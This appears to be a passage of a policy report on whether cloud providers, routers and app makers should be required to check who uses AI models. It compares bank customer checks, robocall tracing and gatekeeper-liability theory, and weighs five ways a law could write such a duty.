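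The same arithmetic applies to a cloud provider whose customer is a toxicology lab or a small security firm. The provider has to pay to investigate flags, but would lose nearly no money by dropping the customer. Large customers would be safe from being dropped this way, since their fees easily cover the reviews.

The administration objects when banks turn away lawful business because of their own standards, and it has objected to Anthropic's refusal of lawful military uses on similar grounds. Gould said the OCC isn't forcing banks to serve everyone, only to judge customers on objective criteria. AI developers facing a similar demand would find it easier to defend a usage policy based on clear, risk-related reasons than one based on their values or reputation.

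### What carries over to AI

| | Banks and payments | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Banks must verify each customer | Often an email address and a card; stricter checks for a few models |
| Sign of harm | The victim's bank returns the payment and gives a reason | Classifier flags, most of them wrong when abuse is rare |
| Licence | Regulators can examine a bank and take its licence away | Routers and cloud marketplaces need no licence to sell access |
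| Reports of suspicion | Required, secret and protected from lawsuits | Mostly voluntary, with no general protection |

The lack of reports of harm is the hardest gap to fill. Somebody who receives a scam email can't tell which model wrote it, so nobody reports it to the provider. An AI version of Nacha's limit would have to count classifier flags. The hypothetical classifier described earlier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, so an honest app would already be at Nacha's limit. An app where one request in 10,000 was abusive would have a flag rate of 0.51%. A limit of 1% would catch only apps where at least about one request in 200 was abusive.

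It would be better to count confirmed cases. If a bank or the police traced a fraud to an app, the provider could record it against that app, and several in a year would be hard to explain away. As with returned payments, the numbers would be small and arrive late, but they would include far fewer errors.

Identity checks carry over to AI more easily. A cloud provider could verify the companies that buy its strongest models, as Anthropic already does for its cybersecurity programme. But checking every student who uses a homework app would be expensive and would create a large store of identity documents. Nacha's approach costs less because the bank has to identify only the merchant, not everyone who pays it.

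Licensing matters because a bank that ignores the merchants its payment processors serve risks its own business, whereas AWS risks at most a dispute with Anthropic, which it partly owns.

Legal protection for reporting is probably the easiest part of banking regulation to copy. A law could let an AI provider report a suspected crime without giving the customer or a later victim a new reason to sue. US law already gives similar protection to online services, which must report child sexual abuse material when they know about it. American banks face legal risk if they fail to report but not if they report, so they and other businesses with this duty, such as money-transfer companies, casinos and securities firms, filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. AI providers with the same incentives, and with classifiers that are usually wrong when they flag rare abuse,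 could easily send the police more reports than anyone would read.

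## What does the fight against illegal robocalls show?

American phone companies pick a few thousand suspicious calls a year and trace each one from company to company until they find out who made it, whereas American banks send the government millions of reports about suspicious payments. Call tracing is relevant to AI because a phone call, like a request that reaches Claude through a router, often passes through several companies that each know only the ones next to them in the chain.

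A robocall is an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful, such as a school's message about a snow closure. Others come from people who pretend to be a bank or a tax office, and who often fake the number on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person.

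Suppose a scammer buys service from a small internet phone company. That company passes the calls to a larger carrier, which passes them to another, until the last carrier rings the victim's phone. The route usually includes four or more companies, according to the Industry Traceback Group's *Combatting Illegal Robocalls* (2021). The victim's carrier can see which company delivered the call but not who dialled it. The small company knows the scammer's account but earns money from every call the scammer makes.

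### The rules for carriers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, has built most of the current system since Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019. Its rules start with the company that sells service to the caller. That company must know its customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal calls off its network, but it can decide how.

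The company must also use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach signed data to each call, including its own name, the caller's number and a level of assurance. The victim's carrier verifies the signature and uses the assurance level to help decide whether to connect the call, label it "spam likely" or block it. Large carriers have had to use STIR/SHAKEN since June 2021.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows how often calls at each attestation level were robocalls. TransNexus sells signing software, and its figures come from calls its customers received.

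| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for | Share that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the number is theirs | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, usually because the call came from another network | 7.8% |

The attestation level describes the caller's identity, not their intentions, so a scammer who rents a phone number in the ordinary way can properly get an A.

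Every carrier must also file its plan for preventing illegal calls with the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Other carriers must refuse calls that come directly from a company without a filing, so the FCC can disconnect a carrier from the American network by deleting its entry. After a mass deletion in August 2025, other carriers had two business days to stop accepting calls directly from the deleted companies, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025).

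Finally, each carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure the companies that send it calls aren't using its network for a high volume of illegal traffic. If a router had a duty to check the apps that use it, that duty would be similar.

### Tracing one call

Suppose a woman in Ohio gets a voicemail from someone claiming to be her bank. She uses YouMail, an app that filters calls, and flags the message. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes what can happen next:

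1. YouMail sends the call's details and the recording to the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies that the FCC has chosen to trace suspicious calls.
2. The group decides whether the source is credible, whether the call looks unlawful and whether it is worth tracing.
3. It notifies the woman's carrier through an online portal. The carrier looks up the call in its records and enters the name of the company that delivered it.
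4. That company names the one before it, and so on along the route.
5. The company that originated the call identifies its customer and has to investigate. It may warn the customer or close the account.

Since January 2024, each company on a call's route has had 24 hours to answer a trace request. The average trace in 2024 had 4.9 hops, according to the Industry Traceback Group (2025). If every company took the full day, a trace of that length would last about five days. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company on the route.

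A signature can shorten the search because it includes the name of the company that signed the call. In 65% of traces in 2025, the company that originated the call had also signed it, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*.

The group traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024. Those were a tiny share of all such calls, but a robocaller plays the same message to thousands of people, so one traced call can expose a whole campaign. In 69% of the completed traces, the caller received a warning or lost service, down from 84% in 2023. The figure doesn't separate warnings from closed accounts, and a warned scammer may move to another company.

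Some traces fail. In 2024, 77 carriers ignored at least three requests each, and more carriers than before claimed they couldn't find the call in their records. In about 7% of completed traces, carriers reported that someone had hacked a customer's account, much as thieves use stolen keys to access AI models.

### From a trace to a disconnection

Tracing a robocall to its source takes days, but disconnecting a carrier can take months. On 10 September 2025, the FCC notified the company Belthrough that traces had linked it to calls impersonating internet providers. The FCC gave it 48 hours to explain what it was doing about the calls and 14 days to investigate and block them, according to Somos' *FCC's Latest Robocall Crackdown*. Belthrough never gave a meaningful response. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that the FCC issued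 an initial order in February 2026 and removed the company in March.

Belthrough kept transmitting suspicious calls during those six months, so at least one other carrier must have kept accepting them. The duty to check upstream companies should have stopped this without an FCC order. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, suggests that this duty often fails because some carriers care more about revenue than about who sends them calls. It cites a ZipDX analysis in which 25 carriers handled 80% of the illegal calls. Consumer advocates told the FCC that carriers had kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco after numerous traces had identified it.

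Joshua Bercu, who runs the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress in June 2025 that the power to cut carriers off "gives real teeth" to the system (Bercu, 2025). Two months later, the FCC used that power on a much larger scale. It had warned 2,411 carriers about faulty filings in December 2024, and it removed 185 of them on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 on 25 August. By TransNexus' count, that was about 13.7% of all filings.

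All 185 had appeared in traces, either as a source of suspicious calls or for not responding. The FCC removed the larger group for inaccurate filings, so many of those companies may have been careless or defunct rather than criminal. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs signing, reports that some carriers quickly refiled and others had a second filing under a related company's name. By the end of the year, only seven had faced losing their right to sign calls because of a deleted filing. The system's administrator took that right from 99 carriers for unpaid fees.

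If about 1,400 filings made up 13.7% of the total, the database held roughly 10,000 before the removals. By 21 April 2026, it held 10,872. Many of the companies added were probably honest, but the mass removal didn't shrink the network for long.

### Have illegal calls fallen?

The evidence is mixed. The call totals below come from YouMail's index, which FCC (2024) and the Congressional Research Service cite. The complaint data come from the FCC's report to Congress.

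| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All robocalls in a month | 4.1 billion (June 2024) | 4.2 billion (April 2026) |
| Complaints about spoofed numbers | 53,763 (2020) | 29,180 (2024) |
| Complaints about sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list | 92,043 (2020) | 73,028 (2024) |
| Automated texts in a month | 7.3 billion (2021 average) | 19.2 billion (December 2023) |

The total number of robocalls barely changed after the mass removal, but that total includes lawful calls, so scam calls may still have fallen. Complaints more closely reflect what the system is meant to change. Complaints about spoofing fell by 46% and complaints about unwanted sales calls by only 21%, as one would expect if signing made spoofing harder.

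Other explanations are possible. Total robocall complaints had already dropped from about 193,000 in 2019 to 157,000 in 2020, before large carriers had to sign calls (FCC, 2023). Scammers may also have switched to texts, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover, and that would leave people no better off.

Many calls still arrive without a signature. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls that TransNexus measured arrived signed, up from 44.4% in December 2025. The largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers, according to TNS (2026). Signatures also disappear when a call crosses older equipment that doesn't use internet technology. TransNexus suspects that some carriers choose such routes deliberately, to hide which company signed the call (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, 2025).

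A signature's reliability also depends on the carrier that signs the call. The ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A. Some of those A's may be accurate, since a robocaller can have the right to use its number, but the caller pays the carrier that assigns the level.

New carriers are cheap to set up. In 2025, traces of illegal robocalls turned up at least 30 unfamiliar carriers a month on average. Fewer than 10% of traces ended abroad, down from about half in 2020, but investigators rely on carriers to state their own country. Overseas scammers may now be using companies registered in the United States.

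Commsrisk, a trade site that has long criticised the system, argues that signing failed to make caller ID trustworthy, so the system's supporters now pretend tracing was always the goal. That is partly unfair, since the technical standard lists identifying the source of a call among its purposes. But phones often show a "verified" mark beside calls with an A, and a recipient could easily think it means the caller is honest.

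### The fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, who arranged the calls, had paid someone $150 to make the recording with AI. The calls displayed the phone number of a local political figure who was not involved.

Lingo Telecom put the calls on the network and signed them with an A, although the number belonged to someone other than its customer. The signature made the calls look more trustworthy than unsigned ones. The FCC sent Lingo a formal notice on 6 February, after the primary.

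| Party | Role | What the FCC did |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Arranged the calls and faked the number | Fined him $6 million in September 2024, then referred the case to the Justice Department in December |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried the calls and vouched for the number | Proposed a $2 million fine, then settled for $1 million and a plan to check customers better |
| The company behind the voice software | Its tool produced the voice | Its report to Congress lists no action |

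Kramer got the largest penalty, but the FCC can't go to court to collect its fines and refers unpaid ones to the Justice Department. In 2024, neither agency collected any robocall penalties. Lingo had a business to protect, so its smaller penalty was probably easier to enforce.

In February 2024, the FCC confirmed that its limits on "artificial" voices in calls cover AI-generated ones. That ruling applies to people who make calls. A company that only supplies a voice doesn't make or carry the call, so it seems to fall outside these rules.

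Lingo broke the rules by falsely vouching that its customer was entitled to use a particular number, whether or not it knew what the recording said. The FCC could check that claim, which is much easier than proving that a company should have recognised a harmful message.

### What an AI version would need

An AI version of STIR/SHAKEN would start with a signed statement about the end user. Apps can already send an identifier for each user, but usually nobody vouches for it. A tutoring app could sign a request with an A if the student logged in through a school, a B if the app had only the student's email address, and a C if the request came from another company's app. Amazon could then apply stricter filters to C requests without learning any student's name. An app that gave an A to someone it had never checked would be making a false statement, as Lingo did.

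The signature would have to remain valid after passing through a router, which rewrites requests to suit different models. If it covered the text of the prompt, any rewriting would invalidate it, but if it covered only the user's label, the app's name and the time, a dishonest router could copy it onto another request. The rules would therefore have to require routers to pass signatures on intact and make routers responsible for any they misused.

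The system would also need a registry of companies that resell access to models, and cloud providers and developers would have to refuse requests from anyone else. The FCC proposed stricter checks on carriers than on callers because there are far fewer carriers. It counted about 10,900 of them, compared with 471 million phone connections. The same reasoning would apply here, since there are far fewer routers than students.

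The phone registry is weak because it relies on carriers to describe themselves, and some filings have used stolen identities. In May 2026, the FCC proposed that carriers verify the companies sending them calls. Carriers would have to ask each company for a real office address and the names of anyone who owns at least 10% of it, and ask whether another carrier has refused to serve it. An AI registry could require the same information from the start.

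These checks cost small companies more, relative to their size. In July, the trade association INCOMPAS (2026) opposed FCC limits on reselling phone numbers, arguing that the limits would disrupt wholesale deals that help competition. AI router companies could make a similar complaint about a registry, especially if Amazon or Google helped write its entry rules.

A traceback duty would require each company to say within a day which customer sent a particular request. In the tutoring example, Amazon would name the router, the router would name the app and the app would identify the student, which would take at most three days. Each company would need to record who sent each request and when, but not its text, so it could still promise not to store prompts.

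### Where the comparison fails

A robocall victim may know when the call came and have a recording of it. The victim of an AI-written scam usually can't name the model, so a trace would have to start with a flag from the AI provider itself. Because most flags for rare abuse are wrong, a person would have to confirm the abuse before the trace began.

Phone carriers and AI companies also have different incentives. The last carrier on a call's route serves the person who answers the phone, so it has a commercial reason to block scams. The last company in an AI chain serves the person who made the request. If that person is a scammer, none of the companies in the chain has the victim as a customer.

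Removal is also less powerful in AI, because an app that loses access to Claude can switch to an open-weight model without needing another company to accept its traffic. A carrier removed from the database can't reach American phones unless another carrier breaks the rules or the removed carrier finds a way back in.

Finally, tracing a sample of calls works because robocallers need to make many calls. A fraudster who uses AI to write thousands of emails might be caught the same way, but someone who wants instructions for making a toxin may need only one good answer.

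## Should the law require intermediaries to enforce?

American phone companies have a legal duty to keep illegal calls off their networks, but a router that sells access to Claude has no similar duty. It checks its customers because a contract requires it or because it chooses to. A law could change that through gatekeeper liability, which makes a third party legally responsible for wrongdoing it could have prevented.

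The classic account is by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, was interested in people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, such as an accountant who won't approve a fraudulent client's accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to internet companies and quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

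1. The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers, who find a company harder to deal with once it has to be suspicious of them.

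### Crimes or usage policies?

Some misuse of AI is clearly serious and hard to deter. Suppose police catch 2% of the fraudsters who steal $60,000 house deposits with AI-written emails. To make each theft unprofitable on average, courts would have to fine those they convict $3 million, which hardly any could pay. Many fraudsters also live abroad, beyond the reach of the victim's courts.

In most breaches of a usage policy, either a regulator can penalise the offender directly or the conduct is legal in some places. For example, a regulator can identify and fine a company whose symptom checker gives advice without a clinician's review, and the company has a business to lose. Selling software that lets private investigators track people from their public posts is legal in some places.

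A law that made Amazon enforce all of Anthropic's Usage Policy would turn one company's choices into legal duties. Anthropic could change Amazon's legal obligations by revising the policy, and a customer could avoid the policy's restrictions by switching from Claude to Qwen. A legal duty is much easier to justify if it covers serious crimes, whichever model the criminal uses, and leaves the rest of the policy to contracts.

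Even a duty limited to crimes is justified only if it is better than the alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where adding it to the liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing more cheaply than other arrangements would, and that this is difficult or impossible to prove to sceptical policymakers. It would be even harder to prove for AI, because cloud providers don't publish how many customers they suspend or how often those suspensions are mistaken.

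### How the intermediaries compare

| Intermediary | Its own reasons to stop crime | Where a banned criminal can go | Its cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Its contract with the developer and its reputation | Another cloud, a router or an open-weight model | Company records of large customers |
| Router | It could lose its account with a developer | Another router, with a new email address | Passing on end-user identifiers |
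| Wrapper | It could lose the model for all its users | Another app | Sign-up checks |
| App store | Bad publicity and legal threats | The app maker's website | Sending forbidden requests to new apps |

These reasons apply to ordinary fraud, but only weakly. In the earlier letter-writing app example, thirty buyers lost $1.8 million, while the companies in the chain earned a share of a $20 subscription and lost nothing. Incentives seem stronger for the most capable models. Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule for them without any law requiring it, though it expected the rule to hurt its business.

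Reliability is the hardest of Kraakman's conditions for AI to meet, because it depends on what alternatives wrongdoers have. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use models on the big clouds, a new law leads the clouds to ban 900 of them, and 80% of those 900 move to open-weight models on their own machines. Only 180 stop, and the other 720 now use models that nobody monitors. Bans would stop more people whose misuse requires the strongest models, because substitutes are harder to find. If only 10% of the 900 could find one, 810 would stop.

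Zittrain saw the same problem in file sharing. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to copy music, but the decision had no practical effect on how such software was distributed or used. Newer programs no longer depended on a central service that a court could shut down. An open-weight model running on a fraudster's own computer doesn't depend on one either.

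Detection may be affordable for a large cloud. Checking every flag that the hypothetical classifier raised on 10 million requests would take 1,700 hours, or $68,000 at $40 an hour. A second AI model that removed most of the false alarms could cut the cost to about $4,600. But reviewers need text to read, so the law would also have to make AWS store requests that it currently doesn't keep. A wrapper company with three employees couldn't hire the reviewers.

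Kraakman distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper can do, and they suit different companies. Whistleblowers report wrongdoing they detect to the authorities, bouncers refuse to deal with people who fail a simple test, and chaperones watch over clients they know well. The tutoring app could reasonably chaperone its students. AWS can turn away a customer whose company records are false, but it can't chaperone a customer who spends $5 a month.

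Giving every company in the chain the same job would also waste effort. In a paper about securities offerings and mergers, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010) described gatekeepers as an interacting web of protection rather than separate guards who could each stop a fraud alone. If the tutoring app, the router and AWS each ran a filter that wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless questions, and their mistakes were independent, the filters together would block about 1.5% of students' harmless questions. The companies might also check less carefully, each assuming another had checked. A better law would make the app responsible for knowing its users, the router for passing on their identifiers, and AWS for looking for patterns across its customers.

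### The case for a duty

The main argument for a legal duty to enforce is that a few companies handle much of the traffic. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so regulators could affect a large share of business use by inspecting Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies have payment details for every customer and often know much more about the large ones. They can also act quickly, as AWS did in June when the government ordered two models off the market.

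There are also precedents for requiring intermediaries to enforce rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that airlines must verify passengers' identities and, in certain cases, refuse to board them. Laws against child sexual abuse material already impose duties on cloud companies.

The airline comparison is weakest where intermediaries are involved. An airline sees each passenger at the gate, but AWS sees only the router's account and not the customers using it. Withdrawing a model from everybody is also quicker than working out which customers are criminals. Supporters of a duty can reply that the law could require routers to identify their customers too. But the duty would then apply to every small business that resells access, so it would no longer be a light burden on three rich companies.

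### The case against

Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for treating the people being screened only as sources of misconduct and ignoring their rights to privacy and freedom of expression. Laidlaw was writing about search engines and internet providers, but the objection applies at least as strongly to chatbots, since people ask them about illnesses, debts and divorces.

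One reply is that a cloud can check who its customers are without reading their messages. This would protect privacy but miss most fraud, because a fake invoice reminder takes about as much computing as a real one and is hard to spot from usage alone.

Wrongful blocking is a smaller problem if the law penalizes clouds only for leaving accounts open after a person has confirmed the abuse. Penalizing them for leaving flagged accounts open would lead to mass suspensions, since most flags for rare abuse are wrong. Even under the narrower rule, a customer who can't appeal to anyone outside the company would have little protection against a reviewer's mistake.

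The objection about competition is harder to answer. Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini models, and a legal duty to enforce would give it a respectable reason to question or even suspend a company whose app competes with Gemini. *The New Gatekeepers* examines how regulators already use contract terms to make large firms inspect and punish the companies they deal with. It warns that badly designed versions of this arrangement create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have a limited effect on competition, but it covered only customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so the same may not be true of a duty that covered every customer of a model.

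A law could require written reasons for each suspension and an appeal to an outside body, which would make it riskier for a cloud to invent a safety problem. The law couldn't easily reduce the fixed cost of complying. Paying for a lawyer and a review team is a minor expense for Amazon, but it could put a small router out of business and push its customers to the large clouds.

Stricter rules could also push honest customers towards open-weight models. A law firm that refuses to let AWS store its questions might install a model on its own server, where no one outside the firm would notice if a clerk used it for fraud. The law could be extended to companies that host open-weight models for others, which would cover most customers who can't afford their own machines, but not the law firm.

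### Customer checks for computing power

American policy on clouds and AI has so far concentrated on computing power, not access to finished models. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud companies to check any customer that rents enough computing power to train one of the strongest models. They preferred this to relying only on limits on chip exports, because a cloud company can cut off access at any time, but a government can't take back an exported chip.

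The scheme would rely on billing records. Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many calculations a customer has run without seeing any code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. A customer that reached the threshold would have to show who owned and ran it, or lose access. Few customers would be affected, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million.

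Heim and colleagues developed the idea into four roles for clouds: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. They estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A customer could not disguise that much computing as an ordinary application such as a tutoring app.

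Neither scheme was designed for people who use finished models. Egan and Heim left the computing used to run trained models to later work. Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell ready-made models, though they thought the four roles could help there. Their method works because training a huge model takes an unusual amount of computing, but misusing a finished model need not. Generating thirty fraudulent emails, for example, takes less computing than generating one long, honest report.

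The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in 2024. It would have made American companies that rent out computing power, and their foreign resellers, verify the identities of all foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. According to Heim and colleagues, critics said the identity checks would do little against hackers, invade privacy and make American clouds less competitive. A criminal could also have avoided the checks by using an American shell company. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but an order from his first term had already called for identity checks on cloud accounts.

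Export controls have since moved in the same direction. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required certain applicants for chip export licences to list their remote users who were located in any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia, or whose parent companies were based there. The buyer also had to check its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies getting around chip controls by renting chips through the cloud.

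On 19 November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, put its own rule on remote access into effect. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

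"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 of them, an eightieth of the 60,000 in Heim and colleagues' estimate. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several linked data centres. The rule also covers chips an operator starts using for such customers after the original export.

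Two features would be useful in a law about access to models. The rule depends on who ultimately owns the customer, so it treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese. US export law can also treat a company as knowing something if it deliberately avoided finding out. By contrast, American courts have sometimes let a bank avoid liability for helping a fraud when it merely ignored warning signs.

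But the rule depends mainly on where customers are headquartered rather than how they use the computing power, so it won't cover a fraudster in the United States. It also formally repealed a Biden-era control on exports of some models' weights, the parameters that training produces. The September advisory on distillation did cover access to finished models, but only made recommendations.

### Five ways to write a duty

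| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and suspension | No general monitoring | Checking reports, including false ones | Few victims know which company to notify |
| Shared warnings between firms | A banned customer can't simply move to another cloud | One firm's mistake follows a customer everywhere | Criminals use new names |
| Identity checks for the most capable models | Covers models that are hardest to replace | Delays for small labs and foreign researchers | Shell companies, or open-weight models that catch up |
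| End-user identifiers with traceback | One abuser can lose access without everyone else | A record of who sent which request | Dishonest apps invent users |
| Liability with protection for good faith | Companies choose the checks that suit them | Lawsuits and excessive caution | Protection that is too easy or too hard to get |

Notice and suspension would require a company to investigate a credible report and, if it was right, suspend the customer by a deadline. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* explains that European law limits a similar duty for companies that store content, which need only remove material that is clearly illegal without a detailed legal or factual investigation. AI misuse is often harder to recognise. A fraudulent email may look like an ordinary letter from a lawyer, and AWS can't match it to a customer if nobody stored the model's answer. The most useful reports would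 come from police, banks and developers that had already traced a crime to a particular app. The law would also need to penalise false reports, which rivals might send to get an app suspended.

A duty to share warnings would help detect the scammer who spreads 90 suspicious requests across three clouds. Egan and Heim note that American competition law may restrict information sharing between rivals, though the authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information is unlikely to be a problem. They also mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. AWS and Google could use it to compare the tax numbers of suspended customers. If 10,000 businesses were on the shared list and 5% of the listings were mistakes, 500 innocent businesses could lose access to every major cloud at once. The list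 should therefore include only abuse that a person has confirmed, and entries should expire.

Identity checks for the strongest models fit Kraakman's conditions best. The potential harm is greatest, criminals have the fewest substitutes, and the number of customers can be small enough for a person to read their documents. Lawmakers could adapt Egan and Heim's list of requirements, which includes the company's registration, its directors and owners, the purpose of the work and the names of anyone the customer passes access to. Comparing later use with the stated purpose is probably the most valuable check, since a shell company can have perfect paperwork.

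These checks would be expensive if they spread to everybody. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The list of covered models would have to change as open-weight models improved, or the law would cover models whose equivalents anyone could download. Criminals would also try to keep their activity just outside the rule. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits to stay under the limit.

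End-user identifiers with traceback would let AWS ask who sent a particular request without storing anyone's text. But the identifiers would create a record of each person's AI use, even if it contained only times and scrambled names. Police or a divorcing spouse's lawyer might demand that record. Limiting how long it is kept would reduce the risk, but a short limit would also stop investigators from tracing frauds that victims reported late. Dishonest apps could invent users, so the law would need a penalty for false identifiers, as phone regulation has for false signatures.

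Liability gives companies the most freedom, but its effects depend heavily on the details. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, would make online gatekeepers too cautious. Suppose AWS earns $80 a year from each of 10,000 small chemistry apps, and every year a user of one of them causes $1 million of harm. Strict liability would cost AWS an average of $100 per app, so it would make more money by dropping all 10,000. That calculation leaves out the apps' value to honest chemists.

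A law could avoid this by making companies liable only if they lacked reasonable checks, and protecting those that had them. Deciding what should earn that protection is difficult. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, discussing a proposal to give gatekeepers immunity for reporting misconduct, warns that immunity could weaken the deterrent effect of existing rules, but that without it the duty to report might be just another burden. An AI provider that got immunity just for reporting could send the police every flag, right or wrong, and keep serving every customer. Protection should therefore depend on what the provider does after confirming a crime, such as suspending the customer within two days.

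Companies also have to believe that a regulator will enforce the duty. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply and customers tried harder to avoid triggering them.
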